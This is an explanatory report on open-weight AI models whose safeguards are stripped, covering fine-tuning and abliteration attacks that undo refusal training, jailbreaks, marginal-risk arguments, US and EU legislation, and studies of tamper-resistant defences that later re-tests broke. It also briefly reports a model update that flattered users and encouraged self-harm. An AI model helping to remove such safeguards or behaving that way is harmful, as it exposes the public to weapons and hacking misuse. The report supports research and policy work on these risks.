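# Misuse of safety-stripped AI models and policy responses to open-weight releases

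## What open-weight models are and why their safeguards can be removed

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, billions of them in most current systems, and they determine how it responds to a request. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the GLM series from the Chinese company Z.ai are open-weight models. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through its developer's service. Developers of both kinds use safeguards against misuse. The developer of a closed model controls its safeguards for as long as it offers the model, but anyone who has the weights of an open-weight model can switch off or undo most of its safeguards. Legislators, researchers and companies have argued since 2023 about how much that matters and what to do about it.

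An open-weight release includes less than an open-source one. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) divides an advanced model into training data, code and weights, and notes that many releases advertised as open contain only the weights. Nobody can rebuild such a model from scratch without the data and training code, but this hardly matters for misuse. The weights are the product of training, which is the expensive part, and they are enough to repurpose the model.

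Access to a model can also fall between open and closed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes a range that starts with models that outsiders cannot use at all. Next come chat apps and programming interfaces, followed by services that let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) while the weights stay on the developer's machines. The developer loses control only at the next step, when others can download the weights.

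A person with a model's weights can run it on their own computer or a rented one, study its internal workings, fine-tune it, edit the weights directly, and publish the result as a derivative model. How practical this is depends on the model's size. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), written jointly by Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, notes that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. But once a skilled team has removed a model's safeguards and posted the altered copy, people without those skills can download it.

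### The layers of safeguard

The earliest safeguard is filtering the training data. Developers can leave out, for example, technical papers on dangerous pathogens, so that the model never acquires that knowledge. This safeguard survives release better than any other because the weights contain no suppressed knowledge for a user to restore. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training.

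Filtering training data has limits. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude from the experiments so far that filtering works for removing a whole scientific domain, but not for a niche topic or a simple tendency such as toxicity. They also question how well it can separate closely related skills, such as attacking and defending computer systems. A user can also give a filtered model the missing documents, or a search tool to find them, and ask it to work from those.

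The next step is refusal training, in which developers train the finished model on examples and human ratings until it declines harmful requests. This training changes the weights, so people who download them get both the refusal behavior and the means to remove it. Tse and colleagues report that a small amount of further training on harmful examples can reverse refusal training. A business can also weaken it by accident when fine-tuning a model on harmless data for ordinary use. Since 2024, researchers have tried to build refusals that survive such changes, but have found this hard to do robustly.

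The remaining layers sit outside the model. Classifiers are separate programs that screen what users type and what the model produces, and block what looks dangerous. They are among the most effective protections against misuse on a hosted service. A developer can also publish a classifier alongside open weights, and a company building a customer product may find it useful, but Casper and colleagues observe that anyone running the model privately can trivially disable it.

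Because the developer of a closed model controls access to it, it can back up its classifiers by watching for patterns of abuse, checking who its customers are, closing accounts, or taking the whole model offline. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, treats these options as permanently lost once the weights are public. A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model can still screen and ban its own customers, but no one can screen or ban people who run the model themselves. Their misuse is also harder to investigate afterward, since the developer has no logs that would connect a particular misuse to a particular person.

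A released model therefore keeps two of these protections. The filtering of its training data is incomplete but hard to reverse, while its refusal training is easy to reverse.

### Why a model can lose its refusals and keep its abilities

Refusal training mostly changes how a model responds to requests. It removes little of what the model learned earlier in training, so a user can weaken the refusals and keep most of the knowledge. In its July 2026 policy statement, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the US open-weight developer Thinking Machines cites research that traced refusal to a narrow feature of a model's internal activity and to the first few words of its replies. The company concludes that open-weight developers cannot treat refusal as a durable safeguard.

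People remove a model's refusals either by fine-tuning it or by editing its weights directly. The second method is called abliteration, from "ablation" and "obliteration", and it produces an abliterated model. "Safety-stripped" covers models altered in either way.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation FAR.AI, measured what stripping does to a model's usefulness for harm. They put two quantities together. One was accuracy on multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and hacking. The other was compliance, the share of openly harmful requests that the model answered instead of refusing. Their estimate of "effective dangerous capability" is the product:

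effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

A model scores close to zero if it refuses nearly everything or has little knowledge. Removing the safeguards raises compliance and leaves accuracy roughly unchanged. The safety gap is the difference in score before and after removal. Across Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models ranging from half a billion to 405 billion weights, the gap widened with size because the larger models had more knowledge for the refusals to block.

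Multiple-choice accuracy is only a proxy for the ability to guide a person through a real attack, and the models tested are now old. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 study from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes abliteration as uncertain for the largest models, with a measurable loss of performance in many cases. An altered model therefore keeps most of its ability but probably not all of it, and the loss has to be measured for each model.

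### Jailbreaks and altered weights

A jailbreak is a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards without changing its weights. The user might disguise a request as fiction, put it in code, or split it into harmless-looking pieces. Jailbreaks work on both closed and open-weight models, but the developer of a closed model can respond by retraining it, adding a filter or banning the account. With a safety-stripped model, the user can ask plainly and get an answer on a machine that no developer can monitor.

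In November 2026, investigators at the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of the US Congress, got past the safeguards on four major AI platforms and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive (Gliha and Freeman, 2026, *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*). This was a jailbreak, because users of a hosted platform have no access to the model's weights.

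Resistance to jailbreaks is weak evidence that a model will resist having its safeguards stripped. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 30 malicious hacking requests, then repeated them with the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The model refused most requests either way, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) presents such results as a lower bound on how easily the model can be misused, because the testers used only prompts and did not alter the weights. A user who hosts a model privately can get around its safeguards even if it resists jailbreak prompts.

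Politicians and the press usually use the same name for jailbreaking a model and for stripping out its safeguards. Government researchers who showed members of Congress some altered models in April 2026 called them "abliterated", but the House Homeland Security Committee called them "jailbroken", as did the Politico story about the session, which appears on the committee's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026) page. The story then described real jailbreaks, in which users bury a forbidden question in dense academic language, but didn't distinguish them from the altered models. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) also used "jailbroken" for the models in that briefing. The confusion matters because the remedies differ. A law requiring stronger filters on chatbots would make jailbreaks harder but would do nothing about a stripped model on someone's own computer.

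### Why nobody can take a release back

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model then behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. A few months later, it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, and it could not do the same for copies people had downloaded. Casper and colleagues compare the two cases and put downloads of gpt-oss-120b at over 3 million a month from a single hosting site.

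Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which deters casual users but does not remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. Developers can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Licence terms are a weak substitute for control. Meta's licence forbade military use of its models, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military researchers used them anyway. Because an open release cannot be reversed, developers have a reason to wait when they are unsure.

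### What openness offers

People who run an open-weight model control their own copy, which lets them remove its safeguards but also provides most of the benefits. The clearest benefit is privacy, because a hospital or law firm can run the model on its own premises without sending records to an outside company. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, listed confidentiality as a benefit in its 2024 report on open models, along with wider participation in research and a market less dominated by a few large developers.

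Open-weight models can also cost less to use. AISI compared what it would pay, at the developers' advertised prices, for one long run of a simulated network attack. The run would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro got less far through the exercise. Users can also adapt an open-weight model to needs that a large provider might neglect, such as a minority language or the drafting conventions of one country's courts. Organisations can build their work around the model knowing that no provider can alter or retire it.

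Open weights benefit safety research too. Researchers learned much of what they know about the weakness of refusal training by examining open weights, which they could not have done through a chat window. Defenders also modify models. The winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists safety research and the decentralisation of power among the benefits of open weights, but warns that some models might enable acute misuse if their developers released the weights, even with safeguards.

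The size of the economic benefits is harder to establish. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models specifically and had to argue by analogy from open-source software. Users can also get some of the benefits without downloading a model. Thinking Machines, which sells a hosted fine-tuning service, argues that such a service offers most of the benefits of openness while still letting the provider monitor use and revoke access. That seems right for adaptation and some research, but much less so for privacy and independence, which depend on having no provider between the user and the model.

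### Uplift and marginal risk

Arguments about whether a release is too dangerous often use two measures, uplift and marginal risk. Uplift is how much better people do a harmful task with a model than with the tools they already had. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a 2025 paper, describes how researchers usually measure uplift, by comparing how people perform a task with and without AI assistance. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools, including other models, make possible.

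An example with invented figures shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose 100 untrained people attempt some harmful task. With a search engine and other ordinary tools, 10 succeed. With the best safety-stripped model already online, 18 succeed. A developer then releases a new open-weight model, somebody strips it, and with that one 20 succeed. The new model's uplift over ordinary tools is 10 people in 100. Its release adds only 2, because the other 8 could have succeeded anyway. Had no comparable model been online, the release would have added all 10. (Success rates are only part of risk, which also depends on how many people try and how much damage each success does.)

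Thinking Machines reasoned this way before releasing its Inkling models. It trained versions that complied with harmful requests, tested them on weapons-related and hacking tasks, and found no new uplift, because they performed about as well as open-weight models that anyone could already download. The argument is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the baseline, which keeps rising. Thousands of text models with their refusals trained away are already in circulation, and AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking by only four to seven months. If the total starts at the invented figure of 18 successes and five developers each release a model that adds 2 more, each can truthfully report a small marginal risk even though the total rises to 28.

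## 2023 to 2025: early warnings to lawmakers and the first laws

A leak drew Congress's attention to the risks of open-weight models. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model that approved researchers could download. Within days someone had put the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central operator, and from then on anyone could download it. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. In June they wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking how the company had weighed the risk of a leak and what it had done since to limit the damage (U.S. Senate letter, 2023).

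The senators acknowledged that open models let a larger community find and fix flaws, and might keep a few companies from dominating the field. They also acknowledged that people had already misused ChatGPT, a closed model, for malware and phishing. But they complained that Meta seemed to have made no meaningful risk assessment and had built few restrictions into LLaMA. For example, when asked to write a note from someone posing as a person's son and begging for money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. They cited only minor misuse of LLaMA, which people had used to automate conversations on Tinder. The worst harm they cited from an open model was the use of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make pornographic fakes of real people, mostly women.

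The worry in 2023 was about a model that had hardly any safeguards to strip. VentureBeat reported that experts saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI, and that Meta reaffirmed its commitment to open science. In July, Meta published the weights of Llama 2, whose chat versions had extensive refusal training.

### Amodei's forecast about biological weapons

A week after that release, on July 25, 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified before the same subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) asked the senators to concentrate on the dangers of the next two to three years, especially in biology. He said that some steps in making a biological weapon require expert knowledge that nobody can find through Google or in a textbook. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI models could supply this knowledge, and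 found that the models of the time supplied some of it, "incompletely and unreliably". If progress continued, he saw a substantial risk that models would be able to supply the rest within two to three years, unless developers put safeguards in place. Near the end of the hearing, he told senators to plan for 2025 or 2026, with some chance of 2024, according to the *Transcript* published by Hendrix (2023).

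The Senate had little means of checking this. Amodei described the study only in outline and offered senators private briefings. Secrecy makes sense for findings that could help an attacker, but outsiders could not judge the size of the effect without knowing how the experts had tested the models or what they had compared them with. The forecast was also weak because Amodei supported it with general trends. The number of chips used to train a model was growing by a factor of two to five each year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these figures imply that the resources behind a model were growing roughly 6 to 20 times a year, but they do not show how much that growth improves a model's skill at biology.

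Amodei was more moderate on open models. He thought the ones released so far posed relatively limited risks, and he saw room for small and medium-sized ones. But he was worried about companies releasing larger and larger models that they could not control after release. He suggested challenging advocates of open release to find safeguards that are harder to get around.

Anthropic sells closed models, so it had a commercial interest in this argument. But the other two witnesses were academics, and they went at least as far. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and a longtime supporter of open source, wanted the government to define which systems are dangerous and make sure they are carefully evaluated before release. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared releasing a dangerous model to selling enriched uranium in supermarkets. He argued that if a buyer made a bomb, the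 seller should bear some of the liability.

The three-year period in Amodei's forecast ended in July 2026. His timing holds up fairly well for closed models. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons, and other leading developers took similar precautions that year. But failing to rule out this risk is a weaker finding than showing that a model can fill in every gap. Only uplift trials can measure what a novice gains, and those came later. Amodei had also made his forecast conditional on a lack of safeguards. Developers of closed models added safeguards as their models became more capable, but three months after the hearing a small experiment showed how little refusal training would protect open-weight models.

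### Cheap fine-tuning and the marginal-risk reply

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned the refusal-trained models that Meta had just released to comply with harmful requests. The work cost less than $200 and used one graphics processor. Fine-tuning cut the largest model's refusals from 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%) to 5 (0.6%). The model's scores on two general ability tests rose by about one percentage point each. The researchers did not release the altered weights or the training data.

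The experiment measured whether the model answered, but not whether its answers would help anyone do harm. Lermen and colleagues thought the danger from models of that generation was limited. They advised developers to evaluate the risks from fine-tuning before deciding whether to release a model, a step Meta had not discussed in its published account of its safety work.

In February 2024, 25 researchers answered the growing number of warnings about open models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that most such warnings failed to establish marginal risk. Most of the group worked at universities or nonprofits, though some worked for organisations with a stake in openness, including Meta and Hugging Face. They set out six steps for a complete analysis:

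1. Name the threat and the people likely to carry it out.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They then checked seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. They stressed that this meant only that none of the six was enough on its own to show added risk, not that the studies were wrong.

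Kapoor and colleagues assessed the added risk of open models in two cases. They rated it low for finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the same models, and the group knew of no malicious users who had succeeded this way. They rated it considerable for sexual images made without consent, because open image models let people with no special skill make pictures of a particular person on a laptop or phone, and there were already real victims. The group saw no feasible way to stop general-purpose image models from spreading, but thought a crackdown on versions tailored for this abuse was feasible and warranted, an early argument for acting against altered copies while leaving the original releases alone.

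They disagreed with Amodei more directly on biology, citing two 2024 studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding the necessary information. They added that information might not be the main barrier in any case.

The $200 experiment is compatible with the marginal-risk argument, because Kapoor and colleagues were asking how much harm refusal training had been preventing. It may well have prevented little in the models of 2023, but the amount changes as models improve. The low rating for software flaws rested on a stated assumption that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption was reasonable in early 2024, but it is a poor basis for judging the open-weight models of 2026, some of which can complete much of a simulated attack on a company network.

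### Why NTIA chose monitoring

Federal officials adopted marginal risk as their own standard. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that told the Commerce Department to consult the public about open-weight models and report on their risks, their benefits and the right policy. NTIA did this work, receiving 332 comments, holding two public events, and publishing its findings in July 2024. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater for open-weight models than for closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies such as search engines, and greater than the risk from open-weight models already in circulation. The report also addressed the problem of a rising baseline, warning that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

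NTIA found the evidence thin and concluded that no model, open or closed, then gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could get from the internet. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim a year earlier that models could already supply some knowledge the internet lacked. Both conclusions came from tests of early models, and the details of Anthropic's tests were not public, so outsiders could not resolve the disagreement. On hacking, NTIA considered the added risk unclear and thought phishing and similar deception might be the most significant near-term concern. The order had limited the inquiry to models with at least tens of billions of weights. This excluded the smaller image generators used to make much of the AI-generated sexual abuse material, where the evidence of harm was already strong.

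NTIA compared three policies. Restricting the release of weights might keep some dangerous abilities from criminals and hostile states, but it would also slow safety research and could drive investment abroad. It would not bind foreign developers, and some commenters thought it would violate the First Amendment. Promoting openness, or leaving it alone, would make it harder for the government to understand new risks or prepare for them. NTIA preferred a third policy: collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds set in advance, and restrict particular classes of model later if the evidence justified it. It concluded that the evidence at the time could not show that restrictions were warranted, or that they never would be.

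Waiting for evidence is risky because nobody can take a release back, and NTIA acknowledged that proof of a danger might appear only after developers had released the model that posed it. It proposed using closed models as an early warning, since open-weight models were likely to match them within months or years. This would give the government roughly as long to act as open-weight models take to catch up. For hacking, AISI's estimate leaves an agency only a few months to test a new ability and agree on a response, and Congress usually needs longer than that to pass a law.

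President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, leaned much further toward promoting openness. It presented open-weight models as valuable to start-ups, businesses with sensitive data and academic researchers, and as a strategic asset, because American models could become the standard that other countries build on. It left the decision to release with developers and gave the government the job of creating favorable conditions, for instance by helping researchers and start-ups get computing power. The plan also addressed misuse. It assigned CAISI to evaluate leading models for national security risks, and proposed that federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. Such screening works the same way whether or not a would-be attacker's model has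 safeguards.

### SB 1047 and modified models

In August 2024, California's legislature tried to regulate modified models by passing the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually called SB 1047. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model and taken on all of a developer's duties. The original developer would have stayed responsible for most lesser changes, because the bill treated the changed copies as "derivatives" of its model.

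Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or comparably grave harm. It would also have had to explain how its tests accounted for later modifications, which the bill expressly defined to include removing safeguards. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not have released the model. The bill also reflected the marginal-risk argument by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

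Other duties applied only to copies of a model that the developer controlled. The developer had to be able to shut down those copies, but did not have to recall published weights. The same limit applied to reports of safety incidents, according to the copy of the bill in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million.

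Campaigners for the bill argued in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that a developer could still release any covered model openly after testing it and making a reasonable judgment about the risk. The bill's text did allow this, but a careful developer would have had to assume that someone would repeat the $200 experiment on its model, so refusal training could count for very little in that judgment. The developer would have needed to show that the model lacked dangerous abilities or had safeguards that survive modification. SB 1047 could therefore have worked much like a ban on open release for models with strong dangerous abilities.

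The bill's definition of a derivative also had an odd gap. In July 2024, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), the bill counted copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations as derivatives. The final text added that the fine-tuning must cost more than $10 million. At the price implied by the bill's main threshold ($100 million for 10^26 operations), 3 × 10^25 operations would cost $30 million. Read literally, the clause covered only fine-tuning that cost between $10 million and $30 million, so a copy fine-tuned for $200 would not have counted. An abliterated copy would still have been a derivative, because the bill defined fine-tuning as exposing a model to more data and set no minimum cost for other modifications. This was probably a drafting slip, since it is hard to see a reason for the distinction. It might not have mattered much in practice, because the developer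 had to plan for modifications of every kind.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that rules for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He did not mention open weights, but his point about size is relevant to them. Three months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its V3 model, which SB 1047 would not have covered. V3 was among the strongest open-weight models of its day, and DeepSeek put the cost of its final training run at about $5.6 million.

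### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom said he agreed with its author about the need to act before a catastrophe. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that he had enlisted leaders in the field to help the state find another approach. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the ban on releasing a model that poses unreasonable risk. Developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a model. Those with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it. Developers have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in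 imminent danger. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 has no separate rules for open weights. It defines deployment broadly enough to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights triggers the same duties as launching a chatbot. The law does not require a model to remain safe after someone modifies it, so a company could disclose that its model's refusals are easy to remove, release the weights, and still comply. For open-weight releases, the law's value is that regulators and the public can hold large companies to what it makes them put in writing.

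New York also began with a stricter bill than the one it enacted. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the deployment ban and brought the act close to SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

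### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the only one of these laws with an explicit exemption for open models. Since August 2025, every provider of a general-purpose model has had to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to businesses that build on the model. Providers of open-source models can skip the last two duties if they publish the weights, architecture and information on use, and if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it allows only research or excludes companies with very large numbers of users, so some well-known open-weight models are not exempt.

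The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. Providers of such models must test them, assess and reduce the risks they pose across the EU, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. The act's preamble lists the potential to remove guardrails among the factors in systemic risk. It also gives a reason for notifying the Commission early about a planned open release: compliance is harder to secure once the weights are out. These duties are closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53, because the provider has to reduce the risk as well as describe it.

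Under the Commission's guidelines, anyone who modifies a model becomes a provider in their own right if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications currently reach this level. The measure it chose is easy to apply, but computing power is a very poor indicator of whether a modification is dangerous, since adapting a model to a new language can take far more of it than removing the refusals.

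The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order can end access to a closed model across the EU, but for an open-weight model it achieves little beyond taking down the provider's own page. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

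### Who answers for a stranger's copy?

Suppose a large American company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations at a cost of $150 million, and publishes the weights in Europe and the United States. A stranger spends $200 fine-tuning the model until it stops refusing harmful requests, then posts the altered copy. Someone else uses that copy to cause a disaster. Ordinary criminal law applies to the person who caused the disaster, and may apply to the stranger if they meant to help cause it.

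| Law | Does the stranger take on a developer's duties? | What the original developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No. The threshold is $10 million of fine-tuning. | Reasonable care before release, including tests that allow for modified copies |
| SB 53 | No. The stranger has not used 10^26 operations. | A published risk plan, a report at release, and incident reports |
| RAISE Act, as amended | No, for much the same reason. | Similar disclosures, with incidents reported within 72 hours |
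| EU AI Act | No. The threshold is a third of the original computing power. | Testing and reduction of systemic risk, and reports of serious incidents |

The stranger falls far below all of these thresholds. A third of the original training would cost about $50 million, 250,000 times what the stranger spent. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reassured readers that the bill would not apply at all to people who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model. Legislators deliberately exempted small spenders to spare the students and small businesses who adapt models for harmless reasons, but a threshold based on cost cannot separate these people from someone who strips out refusals for $200.

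The original developer answers mainly for its own preparations. In California, it could pay a fine for ignoring its published plan or failing to report the incident, but SB 53 does not make it liable to the victims. In the EU, it could pay a much larger fine if it had done too little about a foreseeable risk, and by 2025 it would have been hard to argue that the removal of refusals was unforeseeable. Russell's uranium comparison raised the question of whether victims could sue the developer for releasing the model at all. These laws leave that question to general liability law.

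Fewer duties apply if the original model is smaller. DeepSeek's V3 took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations to train, by the usual estimate, which puts it below every threshold in the table. An outsider who removes the safeguards from a model of that size has no developer duties under these laws. The model's original developer has none in California or New York. In the EU, it has only the basic duties on documentation and copyright, unless the Commission designates the model as a systemic risk.

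## 2024 to 2026: attempts to build safeguards that survive modification

Under SB 1047, a developer could have openly released a model with strong dangerous abilities only if its safeguards would survive modification. In 2024 nobody knew how to build such safeguards. Researchers have since worked mainly on three methods: filtering the training data, making a finished model forget what it learned (unlearning), and training a model so that later attempts to retrain it fail or ruin it (tamper-resistant training).

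Researchers usually measure a safeguard's durability by the number of fine-tuning steps needed to remove it. In each step, the model processes a small batch of examples and the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights. Ordinary refusal training stops working after a handful of steps. The number of steps is a rough measure of protection, because an attacker who can run 100 can usually run several thousand at little extra cost. The data and money an attack needs are better guides to who could carry it out.

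### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

To make a model unlearn a dangerous subject, the developer collects text on that subject and text on subjects the model should retain. The developer then trains the finished model further to scramble its internal activity on the dangerous text while keeping its activity on the other text close to the original. If this works, the model no longer contains the dangerous information, whereas refusal training leaves it in the weights.

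In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tested two unlearning methods on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, using multiple-choice questions as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. Unlearning cut accuracy on the biology questions from 70.5% to about 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and lowered general-knowledge scores by less than two percentage points. But after fine-tuning attacks, biology accuracy rose to between 61% and 65%, so the methods had apparently hidden most of the knowledge without removing it. Tse and colleagues drew the same conclusion about unlearning in November 2026, noting that researchers had broken leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

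Tamirisa and colleagues' own method, TAR, starts from an unlearned model and trains it against simulated attackers. Each round works like this:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how much dangerous knowledge the copy has recovered.
3. Adjust the original model's weights so that the same attack would recover less.
4. Hold the model's handling of ordinary text as close as possible to what it was.

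The training repeats this 750 times, trying to lower a weighted sum:

loss = a × (knowledge recovered after a simulated attack) + b × (damage to ordinary abilities)

A larger *a* makes the model more resistant but also does more damage. Tamirisa and colleagues set *a* at 3 or 4 and *b* at 1. They also found that resistance depends heavily on how the first term measures recovery. When they trained the model to make the attacker's errors as large as possible, it resisted the attack for only a few steps. It resisted for longer when they trained it to make nearly random predictions about dangerous text after an attack.

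They then ran up to 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, on models protected in each subject:

| Subject | Accuracy with no defence | Unlearning alone, after attack | TAR, after attack | General knowledge lost with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61–65% | 35.2% | 12.6 points |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44–46% | 27.1% | 11.7 points |
| Hacking | 46.4% | 41–42% | 28.6% | 7.5 points |

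This was far better than anything before it, but few developers would accept such a loss of general knowledge in a competitive model. TAR also protected refusals much less well than limits on hazardous knowledge. After tampering, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against a model trained with TAR and 72.5% of the time against one with ordinary refusal training.

### The re-tests

TAR's developers later claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In December 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-tested TAR and a second defence, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

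Qi and colleagues, at Princeton and Google, tested the developers' released models, mostly using attacks that the developers claimed to resist. For RepNoise, they reran the original test with the same code, data and settings, except that they allowed random variation between runs, which the original code had prevented. That change alone made the defence fail in some runs, and they found the same weakness in TAR. Small changes to the attack settings or the format of the test questions could also turn a defence's success into failure. The original tests had measured resistance to only a few attacks, and a real attacker can try as many as they like.

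Qi and colleagues accepted that the defences might still make attacks harder, but asked developers to make narrower claims about them, as makers of safes do. One standard rating certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

A second re-test, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), also found that attackers could easily undo defences designed to resist tampering. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues reported that unlearning and tamper-resistant training had withstood at most several hundred training steps in independent tests. Developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples.

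In *TamperBench*, a larger comparison, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five with special defences. They searched 40 variations of each attack for the one that produced the most harmful answers, with harmfulness scored from 0 to 1. They counted an attack only if it lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. The limit matters because crude tampering can produce a model that complies with every request but gives few correct answers. Without the limit, the version of one model that scored as most harmful had fallen from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test.

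All 21 models scored above 0.74 after the worst attack. The undefended ones with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the TAR model got only 18% on the knowledge test before any attack, compared with about 45% for the same model without TAR. Most of that gap came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. One of the seven is designed to make a model lose its general abilities if someone fine-tunes it for harm. On two of the models, the average score with this defence after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the score with no defence. Early results for models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights suggest that larger models are no harder to tamper with.

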